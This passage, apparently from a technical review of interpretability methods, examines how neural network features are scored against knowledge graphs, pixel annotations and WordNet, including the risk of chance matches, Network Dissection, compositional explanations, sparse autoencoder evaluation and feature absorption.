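The graph also includes formation energy, which is among the favourites for the map of the first layer tested. The network was trained to predict formation energy, so this match reveals little about how it makes the prediction. Such a match could still serve as a check on the method, because a network this accurate must represent formation energy somewhere near its output. d'Aquin relied on the same reasoning in 2023 when choosing a measure for the painter maps. Yet formation energy is not among the favourites in the last layer tested, where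 maps also score lowest. Perhaps the network spreads it over many activations there, so that no single feature follows it closely, or perhaps 40 materials are too few to identify the right property reliably.

### What irrelevant properties would score

A decision tree that searches a knowledge graph for the property that best matches a feature can find one that fits only by chance. The same problem arose in 2009, when neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a great many places without correcting for their number and some fitted by luck.

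The size of the effect is easy to work out for a simple case. The calculation below is not from d'Aquin and Klochko. Take a feature with 20 high and 20 low inputs, and a yes-or-no property that is unrelated to it and true of exactly 20 of the 40. Let *X* be the number of high inputs that have the property. If only chance decides which inputs have it, *X* follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X = x) = \frac{\binom{20}{x}\binom{20}{20-x}}{\binom{40}{20}}$$

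A tree with one split predicts "high" for inputs on one side and "low" for those on the other, whichever way round works better. It gets max(*X*, 20 − *X*) of 20 right on each side, so it reaches 75 percent if *X* is at least 15 or at most 5. The two cases are equally likely, and the probability of either is

$$P(\text{accuracy} \ge 75\%) = \frac{2\sum_{x=15}^{20}\binom{20}{x}^2}{\binom{40}{20}} = \frac{530{,}368{,}284}{137{,}846{,}528{,}820} \approx 0.0038$$

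For one property, 75 percent would therefore be a striking result. But the tree picks the best of many. If there are 100 independent properties of this kind, the probability that at least one reaches 75 percent is 1 − (1 − 0.00385)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.32. The same steps give the other rows:

| Training accuracy of at least | One irrelevant property | Best of 100 irrelevant properties |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.11 | above 0.999 |
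| 70% | 0.026 | 0.93 |
| 75% | 0.0038 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0.0004 | 0.035 |
| 85% | 0.00002 | 0.002 |

On average, the best of the 100 scores 71 percent, so a reported accuracy of 74 percent should be compared with about 71 percent rather than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The real graph differs from this model in several ways. Properties that few or most inputs have are less likely to reach 75 percent by chance. One that is true of only 10 of the 40 inputs reaches it only if all 10 are in the same class, which has a probability of 0.0004. Correlated properties also lower the risk of a chance match, because they provide fewer independent opportunities for one. The graph has several measures of atomic radius and more than one scale of electronegativity, so 100 columns may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

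Numerical properties raise the risk, because the tree can also choose the threshold. For a property with 40 different values, the probability that some threshold reaches 75 percent is 2[C(40,10) − 1] / C(40,20), or 0.012, about three times the figure for a yes-or-no property. The formula comes from the exact distribution of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. The paper doesn't state how many properties the graph has, but its lists of favourites alone contain 34 different ones, most of them numerical. With 34 independent numerical properties, the probability that at least one reaches 75 percent is 0.34, and for 70 percent it is 0.94, almost the same as with 100 yes-or-no properties.

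These figures slightly overstate the risk, because scikit-learn picks the split with the lowest impurity, which is not always the most accurate one. For example, a threshold that separates 6 high materials from the other 34 has an impurity of 0.412 and classifies 65 percent correctly. A threshold that produces two groups of 20, split 14 to 6 and 6 to 14, classifies 70 percent correctly but has an impurity of 0.42, so scikit-learn picks the first.

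### Selecting the best features

After choosing the best property for each tree, d'Aquin and Klochko average only the 16 best trees in each layer. This second selection raises the average again, by a different amount for each kind of feature. A map has 25 units, so its average leaves out the 9 worst. An autoencoder has three times as many features as the layer has raw activations. In the narrowest layer, which has 16 raw activations, the average for raw activations includes all of them, while the autoencoder's average includes only the best 16 of 48.

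With the added assumption that features are independent of one another, the model with 100 irrelevant properties also shows the effect of this selection. About 8 of 25 map units would reach 75 percent or more by luck. The other 8 places in the top 16 would go to units at 70 percent, so the top 16 would average 73 percent. The table compares the narrowest layer with a hypothetical layer of 64 raw activations.

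| Raw activations in the layer | Best 16 raw activations | Best 16 map units | Best 16 autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.71 (of 16) | 0.73 (of 25) | 0.75 (of 48) |
| 64 | 0.76 (of 64) | 0.73 (of 25) | 0.77 (of 192) |

By chance alone, autoencoders would beat raw activations by 0.015 to 0.036. D'Aquin and Klochko measured gaps of 0.006 to 0.053, averaging 0.036. Selection could therefore explain much, perhaps all, of the autoencoders' lead. Real autoencoder features often resemble one another, which would weaken this effect, but finding out by how much would require the full set of scores.

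The maps' lead is harder to dismiss as an effect of selection. Maps have the fewest features in total, 175 over the seven layers, so in most comparisons selection helps them no more than it helps raw activations, and it always helps them less than it helps autoencoders. It doesn't help maps at all in the comparison across all layers, where d'Aquin and Klochko took the best 175 trees of each kind, because maps have only 175. Maps still matched the autoencoders in that comparison, and at depth 1 they beat them in six of the seven layers.

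The scores don't establish whether the maps found better concepts. A raw activation ranks materials by one number, so the 20 highest may have little else in common. A map unit ranks them by how closely their whole activation list resembles a prototype. Its 20 highest materials are therefore similar in many respects, and its 20 lowest are all very different from them, which gives a tree many properties that could separate the two groups. Any prototype might have this advantage. One could test this by using the activation lists of 25 randomly chosen materials as prototypes and scoring them in the same way. If they did as well as the map units, training the map would not have improved the score.

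The maps' averages of 0.78 to 0.87 are clearly above the 0.73 that the model predicts for chance, and so are the raw activations of the two global state layers, at about 0.81. But in four of the seven layers, the average for raw activations is 0.743 or 0.744, which is within the range that irrelevant properties could produce. For those four layers, the published figures don't establish d'Aquin and Klochko's claim that the raw activations are interpretable to an extent, "at least more than random".

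### Held-out materials and shuffled labels

The paper doesn't describe testing the trees on held-out inputs or running a control with shuffled labels. Both would be easy to add, and the code is public.

The dataset has close to 70,000 materials, enough for a separate test. One could take the 40 highest and 40 lowest materials for each feature, train the tree on a random half of each group and score it on the other half. If the chosen property is irrelevant, the expected accuracy on the new materials is 50 percent, however many properties the tree had to choose from. Under the same assumptions as before, the chance of reaching 75 percent is 0.0019, half the earlier figure for a single property, because the tree has already fixed which side counts as high. The two halves should not share compounds, because the Materials Project lists many compounds in several crystal structures, and a tree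 that learned to recognise one form would easily recognise another.

Shuffled labels show what the whole search would score on noise. A program randomly reassigns the labels "high" and "low" among the 40 training inputs, trains a new tree with the same properties and depth, and records its accuracy. It repeats this *B* times. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the standard formula for the resulting p-value:

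$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled accuracy} \ge \text{observed accuracy}\}}{B + 1}$$

This test uses the real table, with its correlations and gaps, so unlike the calculation with 100 invented properties, it needs no assumptions about how many properties are independent or how many inputs have each one. According to *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017), a small p-value is a reason to reject the hypothesis that the attributes and the labels are independent.

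A new tree has to be trained from scratch after each shuffle of the labels. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) describes two versions of the test for data split into a training half and a test half. One version keeps the trained classifier and shuffles only the test labels, which shows whether that particular classifier beats chance. The other shuffles the labels and retrains, which shows whether any classifier of this kind can learn to beat chance. Only the second version works for a score measured on the training inputs, because luck affects which property is selected when the tree is trained.

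Testing more features also produces more false positives. Among 175 irrelevant features, about 9 would have a p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.00029. The smallest p-value that *B* shuffles can produce is 1/(*B* + 1), so each feature would need at least 3,499 shuffles to reach that threshold. This is practical for a tree with one split and 40 inputs.

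One could compare extraction methods fairly by drawing the same number of features at random from each, or by reporting the scores of all features. A researcher who only cares about the best features could choose them on one set of materials and report their scores on another. This keeps lucky selection from inflating the reported scores, though a method with more features still has more chances to include a good one.

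A feature that passes all these tests may still score well because of the inputs rather than anything the network learned. Nearly any quantity computed from atomic numbers will separate some chemical families from others, even if the network computing it has random weights. Comparing the trained network with a random one would test whether training contributed to the score, which shuffling the labels can't do.

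### When a feature scores low

d'Aquin and Klochko's suggestion that low scores could be the most valuable results goes back to d'Aquin's earlier work on maps, which raised the possibility that a network trained for a scientific task might group objects by a meaningful property that nobody has yet identified. Yet the published results include only the best trees. No low-scoring feature appears among them, and the suggestion remains untested.

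With MEGNet, there is some reason to suspect that the graph is incomplete rather than that the extraction method failed. The properties in the paper's lists mostly describe elements or the material as a whole, while the network also receives the distances between atoms. Chen and colleagues found that the chemical pattern in the element lists weakens in networks with more blocks, and attributed this to the growing influence of geometry. A feature that responds to the number of neighbours around each atom could be clear to a crystallographer and still have no counterpart in the graph.

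A graph may also group things differently from the network. Europium and ytterbium are lanthanoids, but MEGNet's lists for them are closer to those of alkaline earth metals, such as calcium. Chen and colleagues point out that chemists would also see this similarity. If the tree could only test for an element's official series, a feature for "alkaline earth metals and elements that behave like them" would lose points on every europium compound.

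A third possibility is that the graph contains the right facts but the table loses them. Sodium chloride and boron phosphide have nearly the same average electronegativity, 2.0 and 2.1 on the Pauling scale. But how ionic a bond is depends largely on the difference in electronegativity between the two elements, which is 2.2 in sodium chloride and 0.15 in boron phosphide. A feature that responds to ionic bonding would depend on that difference, which the program discards when it takes the mean. Averaging can also distort code numbers for categories. The number of an element's series is among the favourite properties in the two global state layers, and if the program averages it like any other number, a compound of elements from series 2 and 4 counts as belonging to series 3.

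The simplest way to separate these cases is to show the feature's strongest examples to a materials scientist, or to run Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, in which a judge has to find the one example that doesn't activate the feature. If people can pick out the intruder but the tree scores near chance, the feature is coherent and the problem is in the graph or the table. If they can't, the feature may be meaningless, or it may follow a pattern that people don't see. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start would help tell which, because a feature that reflects something in the network should reappear, while an accident of training is unlikely to.

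Adding the suspected property to the graph tests the explanation directly, provided the new score comes from held-out materials. On the training inputs, adding properties raises the score whether or not they are relevant. In the model above, increasing the number of irrelevant properties from 100 to 200 raises the chance of reaching 75 percent from 0.32 to 0.54.

A researcher could also create a gap on purpose by deleting the number of elements from the graph. The map units that matched this property would then have a known meaning that the graph no longer records, and their new scores would show how a real gap affects scoring. Some scores might barely fall because another property matches those units almost as well. In that case, the gap would produce a wrong definition with a good score instead of a low score that someone might investigate.

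## Labelled images and logical combinations of concepts

The knowledge graph for MEGNet describes each material as a whole. Photographs allow a finer comparison because people can label them pixel by pixel. A program can then check whether a feature is active where the concept appears in the picture. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used such labels to score every unit of a layer against a fixed list of concepts, and later match scores for images build on this method.

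### Pixels, thresholds and detectors

Bau and colleagues merged five collections of labelled images into a dataset called Broden. Its 1,197 concepts are scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images and the others to individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

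The networks under test classify photographs with convolutional layers. A unit in such a layer repeats the same calculation at every position in the image, so it produces a coarse grid of activations instead of a single number. To score a unit against a concept, a program takes four steps:

1. It finds the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions across the dataset.
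2. It enlarges each grid to the size of the image by interpolation.
3. It counts every pixel that reaches the threshold as active.
4. It computes the IoU between the active pixels and the concept's pixels, over all images that have labels of that category.

The unit gets the label with the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

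The cut-off is low, since a unit active on as many pixels as the concept covers passes when 7.7 percent of its active pixels lie on the concept. A unit active on random pixels would fail, with an IoU below 0.005 for any concept. But real activations form patches, and each unit is given the best match among 1,197 labels, so chance matches can score higher than 0.005. Bau and colleagues show clearer detectors on their project page, for things like dogs and trains, with IoUs between about 0.09 and 0.29. They found that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

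The activation threshold also caps the score for common concepts. If a concept covers 20 percent of all pixels and the unit is active on 0.5 percent, the IoU cannot exceed 0.025, even if every active pixel shows the concept. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so a perfect detector of a very common colour could fail the test.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels with crowdworkers, who saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and judged whether the label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of the network AlexNet, people could interpret 194 of 256 units. For those units, the crowdworkers accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of the labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. Since the crowdworkers saw only strong activations, this check measures recall, as Oikarinen and colleagues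 point out, and an overly broad label would pass it.

There is some evidence that the labels reflect what a network has learned. For example, a network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors.

### Rotating a layer's axes

Labelling individual units makes sense only if they are easier to interpret than other directions in a layer. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that they were no easier to interpret than random weighted sums of units. If that were true in general, concepts would appear along most directions, and mixing the units would leave the number of concept detectors about the same. If training instead aligns concepts with individual units, mixing should reduce the number of detectors.

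Bau and colleagues tested this on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They multiplied its 256 activations at each position, *f(x)*, by a random rotation matrix *Q*, so that each new unit was a weighted sum of all the old ones. If *g* is the rest of the network, the rotated network gives exactly the same outputs as the original:

$$r = Q f(x), \qquad g'(r) = g(Q^{\top} r) = g(f(x))$$

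The rotated layer had 80 percent fewer unique detectors, and partial rotations lowered the number by less. Bau and colleagues concluded that training had aligned concepts with units, and that interpretability has to be measured separately from performance, because the rotated network performs as well as the original. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, draws the same conclusion.

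The experiment is good evidence that some directions are more meaningful than others, at least in this layer. But it compares units only with random directions, so it leaves open whether some other directions match concepts better than the units do. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such directions.

### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

A single label can mislead even when it is the best available. One unit in a ResNet-18 network matched "bullring" best, with an IoU of 0.05, but it responded to sports fields in general. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore searched for logical formulas that combine concepts. Their program starts with single concepts and keeps the best ten. It then repeatedly extends the formulas it kept by one concept, using AND, OR and NOT, and again keeps the best ten, until the formulas reach a maximum length.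 D'Aquin and Klochko's decision trees are another way to write such formulas.

One unit matched the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Mu and Andreas give the IoU at each stage but not the pixel counts. The counts below are invented to reproduce their scores, assuming that the unit has 1,000 active pixels and that no pixel is both "water" and "river". The denominator of each IoU is 1,000 plus the number of inactive pixels that the formula covers at that stage.

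| Formula | Active pixels covered | Silent pixels covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 350 | 1,500 | 350 / 2,500 = 0.14 |
| river | 144 | 800 | 144 / 1,800 = 0.08 |
| water OR river | 494 | 2,300 | 494 / 3,300 = 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 480 | 2,000 | 480 / 3,000 = 0.16 |

Adding "river" raises the IoU because it adds 144 active and 800 silent pixels, a ratio of 0.18, which is higher than the IoU of "water" alone. Excluding blue pixels also raises the IoU because it removes 14 active and 300 silent pixels, a ratio of 0.05, which is lower than the current IoU of 0.15.

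The same rule explains why formulas grow so easily. Single labels had an average IoU of 0.059 in this network. At that level, an OR clause raises the score as long as it adds fewer than 17 silent pixels for each active one, which a loosely related concept can often do.

### Longer formulas and higher scores

Allowing longer formulas can't lower the best possible score, because the shorter ones remain available. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), La Rosa and Gilpin note that without a length limit the best IoU would approach 1, although this requires labels detailed enough to distinguish active pixels from inactive ones. Researchers usually limit formulas to about three concepts to keep them readable.

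Mu and Andreas allowed up to ten, which raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. The gain varied a great deal between units:

| Best single label | What the unit responds to, by inspection | 1 concept | Up to 3 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bullring | sports fields | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| vineyard | fields of plants | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| reception | bars and work surfaces | 0.075 | 0.106 | 0.107 |
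| indoor ice rink | gyms, windmills and other things | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.112 |

For the sports-field unit, the longer formula is clearly better. It lists pitches, courts and stadiums and excludes football fields. For the "reception" unit, the three-concept formula is "reception OR work surface OR bar", and adding seven more terms, including "NOT bottle" and "NOT drawer", raises the score by only 0.001.

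A formula can score high without describing a single concept. The last unit's ten-term formula includes ice rinks, boxing rings, windmills and fire escapes, yet it scores higher than the formula for the much more coherent "reception" unit. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and found that 31 percent responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Conversely, a unit can detect one concept even though its formula looks like a random list. The unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

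Mu and Andreas also found that longer formulas were more often unique to one unit. Of the single labels in use, 42 percent belonged to just one unit, compared with 97 percent of the formulas at length three and all of them at length ten. They interpret this as specialization among the units, but longer formulas can differ in small details even if the units are nearly alike. At length three, for instance, three units got "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two others got "sink OR toilet OR countertop".

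Broden's labels and three connectives (OR, AND, AND NOT) give about 15 billion possible formulas of three concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best one. They showed that the usual search had missed the best formula for 9 to 39 percent of units, depending on the network. The loss in score was small. In a ResNet, the affected units averaged 0.073 with the usual search and 0.077 with the new one.

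Some formulas with equal scores also have different meanings. For one unit, the usual search produced "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so there is no evidence for applying the exclusion to ball pits. "(Flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" has the same IoU but applies the exclusion only to flowers, where it can be tested on the images.

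Like the decision trees, long formulas can fit accidents of the sample, so they need testing on held-out data. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend this for every explanation. The risk is especially high for scene labels, which have only 38 images each on average. The formulas are also limited to describing the strongest 0.5 percent of activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide the activations into several ranges and search for a formula for each. d'Aquin and Klochko also cite Dalal and colleagues (2024), who use symbolic methods to label neurons.

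A formula can describe a unit accurately even if the unit doesn't help the network perform well. Mu and Andreas also examined a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Units with higher IoU tended to be active when this network was less accurate (a correlation of −0.60), whereas the correlation was positive in the image network (0.31). Many of the well-matched language units responded to crude cues. One responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and pushed the network towards "contradiction".

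Mu and Andreas tested a few formulas by editing the input. A unit for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the scene label "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, the output of several networks changed to "grotto". This is better evidence than overlap alone, because the formula predicted the effect of an edit. But changing the colour of the water affects many units at once, and they warn against treating their formulas as causal proof.

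### Matching SAE features to annotations

A sparse autoencoder may spread a concept over several features. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, describe this problem in image models that divide a picture into patches. A feature for an object may be inactive on some of the object's patches, where other features are active instead. They attribute this partly to the usual loss, which treats each patch separately and would be the same if the patches were shuffled. Because of this splitting, the best single feature for a concept may score low even if the dictionary represents the concept well.

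Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, allow for this by starting with a concept and searching for a combination of features, the reverse of Mu and Andreas's search. Their SAEs have 128 to 4,096 features and work on the activations of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, with one list of activations per image. The annotations come from CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 attributes such as "striped breast", and COCO, a set of images of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of objects.

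A feature counts as active on an image if its activation is above zero. The program selects the feature that best matches the attribute, removes the images it covers from the target, and looks for the feature that best matches the rest. It combines up to three features with OR and stops early if the F1 score no longer improves.

Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly. Feature A is active on 60 of them and on 10 photographs without one, for an F1 of 120/170, or 0.71. Feature B is active on 30 of the remaining 40 and on 10 different photographs without a striped belly. The combination "A or B" therefore covers 90 of the 100 with 20 false positives, for an F1 of 180/210, or 0.86.

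To choose each feature, Klotz and colleagues recommend a variant of F1 with β = 0.5:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Here *P* and *R* are the feature's precision and recall as a detector of the attribute, so *P* is the share of images activating the feature that have the attribute. A β below 1 gives more weight to *P*. This suits a combination built with OR, because later features can cover images that the first one missed but can't remove its false positives.

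Combinations matched the annotations better than single features did in all four SAE designs. Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an SAE with random weights, measured by the same procedure, to correct for the chance matches that larger dictionaries produce.

The feature that best matches a concept may itself be best described by a different concept, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues show mathematically in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026). In an example from COCO given by Klotz and colleagues, the four images that most strongly activated the best feature for "sports ball" all had to do with tennis, and one contained no visible ball.

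### Editing one attribute at a time

Separating the concept "ball" from the concept "tennis" requires pictures that differ only in the ball. Klotz and colleagues made such pairs with Flux2, an image-editing model. In synCUB, the model changes one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted, and keeps the pose and background. In synCOCO, it removes all objects of one kind from a scene. After filtering, 2,933 pairs remained in synCUB and 2,534 in synCOCO.

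People checked every pair in synCOCO, but only the pairs in synCUB that an automatic classifier had flagged. In a blind check of 150 unflagged pairs, annotators rejected 10.7 percent, so perhaps a tenth of the unflagged pairs contain faulty edits.

The test uses the features already matched to the attribute. Let *m* be 1 if at least one of them is active on an image and 0 otherwise. The change caused by the edit is δ = *m*(edited) − *m*(original). The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, averages this change over all pairs:

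$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \bar\delta_{\mathrm{added}} - \bar\delta_{\mathrm{removed}}$$

If an edit changes a bird's breast from solid to spotted, a feature for "spotted" should switch on (δ = 1) and one for "solid" should switch off (δ = −1). The highest possible score on synCUB is therefore 2. On synCOCO it is 1, because the edits only remove objects. This means scores from the two datasets are not directly comparable. SAEs with random weights scored close to zero on both.

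The four designs differ in how they keep most features inactive. TopK keeps the 32 strongest features for each image, and BatchTopK applies a similar limit to a whole batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, while Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. Klotz and colleagues report most results as curves. For CLIP, these show the following pattern:

| SAE design | Dictionary size with the best match on CUB | TAPAScore on synCUB as the dictionary grows | TAPAScore on synCOCO as the dictionary grows |
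|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,048 | peaks early, then falls sharply | falls beyond about 1,000 features |
| BatchTopK | 512 | rises and falls with the match score | falls beyond about 1,000 features |
| Matryoshka | 256 | rises and falls with the match score | rises up to 2,048, then levels off |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | roughly stable | falls only at 4,096 |

A researcher who chose a dictionary by its match score could pick one whose features respond poorly to the concepts they supposedly stand for. The clearest example is TopK on birds. As the dictionary grew, its features matched the annotations better up to a size of 2,048, but responded less reliably to edits. On synCOCO, the match and edit scores were nearly unrelated across dictionaries when the program combined features, and negatively correlated when it used single features.

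Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, which is reasonable for CLIP. With DINOv2, however, the decline was milder, and Matryoshka's TAPAScore on synCUB was highest with the largest dictionaries. The cause of the decline is also uncertain. A larger dictionary contains more features for things that merely accompany the concept, such as tennis courts, and subtracting a random score doesn't stop the program from selecting them. Its features may also be narrower, so that an edited picture activates a suitable feature outside the chosen three. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features in one TopK dictionary, about half of the bird attributes used more than five. Repeating the editing test with larger combinations would show whether the limit of three explains the decline.

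They also measured how often an edit switched the features for attributes that it should have left unchanged, and found rates of 12 percent on synCOCO and 21 percent on synCUB. The synCUB rate is high for pictures in which only one attribute was supposed to change, although Klotz and colleagues consider both values low. Some of these switches could come from faulty edits, or from features that several attributes share, such as one for "yellow" that helps match both "yellow head" and "yellow throat".

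For comparison, Klotz and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each attribute on the image model's full list of activations. On CUB with CLIP, these classifiers matched the annotations much better than any SAE did. The activations therefore contained the information, but the SAEs had not isolated it in a few features. The same comparison could help explain low scores in MEGNet, though only for properties that the knowledge graph already contains.

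## WordNet and how general a feature is

Bau et al. and Klotz et al. both matched features against a flat list of labels. If a feature is active on every breed of dog, each individual breed is a poor match for it, and the list doesn't show that the breeds belong together. An ontology records such groupings, so researchers can use one to ask how general a feature is as well as what it matches.

WordNet groups words with the same meaning into synsets, each of which stands for one concept. A synset's hypernyms are more general concepts, and its hyponyms are more specific ones. For example, "dog" has "animal" as a hypernym and "beagle" as a hyponym (Diera and Scherp, 2026, *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*). The 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, come from WordNet, so every class already has a place in WordNet's hierarchy.

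### The lowest common concept

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used this hierarchy to score features. Their program lists the ImageNet classes on which a feature is active and looks for the lowest common hypernym. This is the concept that includes all of the listed classes and as few others as possible. It then computes two numbers. The height is the average number of steps from the feature's classes up to that concept, and it indicates how general the feature is. Ontological coverage is the share of the concept's classes on which the feature is active:

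$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}$$

Here *C* is the set of classes on which the feature is active, and *L(h)* is the set of all ImageNet classes under the lowest common hypernym *h*. If a feature is active on both kinds of corgi and nothing else, *h* is "corgi", the height is 1 and the coverage is 2/2, or 1.

The next table uses invented class counts. It also gives the IoU between the feature's classes and the concept "shark or ray", for comparison.

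| The feature is active on | Lowest common concept | Classes under it | Coverage | IoU with "shark or ray" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great white sharks only | great white shark | 1 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| all five classes of sharks and rays | shark or ray | 5 | 5/5 = 1 | 5/5 = 1 |
| all five, and goldfish | fish | 16 | 6/16 = 0.38 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| all five, and submarines | physical object | 950 | 6/950 = 0.006 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

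One stray class can reduce coverage from 1 to almost 0 if it is far enough away in WordNet, because the common concept has to include every class that activates the feature. In the terms used for the "pets neuron", the common concept is the narrowest label with a recall of 1, and coverage is its precision. Searching all WordNet concepts for the one with the highest IoU would avoid this problem, and would still find "shark or ray" in the last two rows.

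A feature that is active on only one class automatically has a coverage of 1, because the class is its own lowest common concept. Olson and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend reading coverage together with height, which is 0 for a single class.

### Coverage in DINOv2

The image model DINOv2 was trained on unlabelled images, so it can't have learned WordNet's categories from class names. Olson and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each of DINOv2's 40 layers, using the activation vector that summarises the whole image. They also scored the model's own units and a set of random vectors.

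| | Number scored | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Original units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

SAE features exceed 0.99 about 80 times as often as random vectors do, a difference far too large to be luck. But only 479 of the 491,520 SAE features, about one in a thousand, exceed it.

It is unclear whether the 479 include features that are active on a single class. Olson and colleagues present the figure as evidence of "superordinate concepts", which suggests that they left such features out, but they don't say so. They describe features as "multi-class" only for layer 36, where 90 features have a coverage of exactly 1 and match groups such as sharks and rays, whales, woodwind instruments and warships. The table also lists 114 SAE features with a coverage between 0.75 and 0.99. A single-class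 feature can't have a coverage in that range, so these must all be active on several classes. At least 204 features therefore match a concept broader than a single class, compared with at most six random vectors.

The figure of one in a thousand also understates how well the later layers match WordNet, because it includes the early layers, where the summary of the image contains almost no information and few SAE features are ever active. In layer 36, the 90 features alone make up one in 137. Most features could not match a group anyway, since a tree with 1,000 leaves has at most 999 branching points and each SAE has 12,288 features. Many features may stand for colours, poses or backgrounds rather than kinds of object.

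Some of the matched groups are very small. ImageNet has only two classes of whales, the grey whale and the orca, so a coverage of 1 for "whale" is much less impressive than it would be for "bird". An earlier paper by the same team, *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), describes a feature in layer 24 that is active on seven species of bird and has a coverage of 0.119, which implies that there are 59 classes under the common concept. If the seven species share something that WordNet doesn't record, such as a habitat, the feature could be perfectly clear and still have this low coverage.

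Olson and colleagues don't report how strongly, or on how many images, a feature must be active for a class to count, which could affect the comparison with the original units. A feature that is active on all 1,000 classes also has a coverage of 1, with the root of the hierarchy as its common concept. An ordinary unit is probably above zero for some images of nearly every class, so with a threshold of zero most units would score close to 1. Since none exceeded 0.75, the threshold was presumably stricter. If units and random vectors still counted as active on more classes than SAE features did, part of the SAEs' advantage comes from the sparsity of their features rather than from what the features mean.

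### Feature absorption

A general feature can also lose coverage because of how SAEs are trained. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a general feature often does not activate on inputs where a more specific feature is active. They call this feature absorption.

Their main example is spelling. Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" by two directions, *s* and *t*, which have length 1 and are at right angles. The word "short" then produces the activations *s* + *t*. An SAE can reconstruct them with one feature for each direction, each with an activation of 1, and the sparsity term adds 2λ to the loss. The "short" feature can instead use the combined direction (*s* + *t*)/√2 with an activation of √2, while the "starts with S" feature stays at zero. The reconstruction is equally exact, but the sparsity term adds only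 1.41λ. Since "short" always starts with S, including *s* in its feature never causes an error. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only together with another, the feature for the more general concept did not activate when the specific one was present.

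They then studied SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-2B. One feature looked like a detector for words that start with S and had an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". Another feature, for variants of "short", activated instead. Its direction was only slightly aligned with "starts with S" (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's), but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. The model had used this feature to spell the word. Switching it off strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but had little effect once they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction.

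To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes all the model's activations as input. They looked for words that the probe classified correctly even though all the main features for the letter were inactive. Such a word counts as a case of absorption if switching off one other feature has by far the largest effect on the spelling and that feature is aligned with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

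Every SAE tested showed some absorption, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because the test misses cases where several features absorb the main feature together or where the main feature is weakly active. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a second measure that includes partial absorption, and extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

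### Match scores for general concepts

Absorption can mislead anyone matching a feature to a general concept. Suppose a dataset has 400 animal classes, 120 of them dog breeds, and an "animal" feature does not activate on any of the dogs because dog features have absorbed it. The feature activates on the other 280 classes and nothing else. Its coverage and its IoU with "animal" are both 0.70, and its F1 is 560/680, or 0.82.

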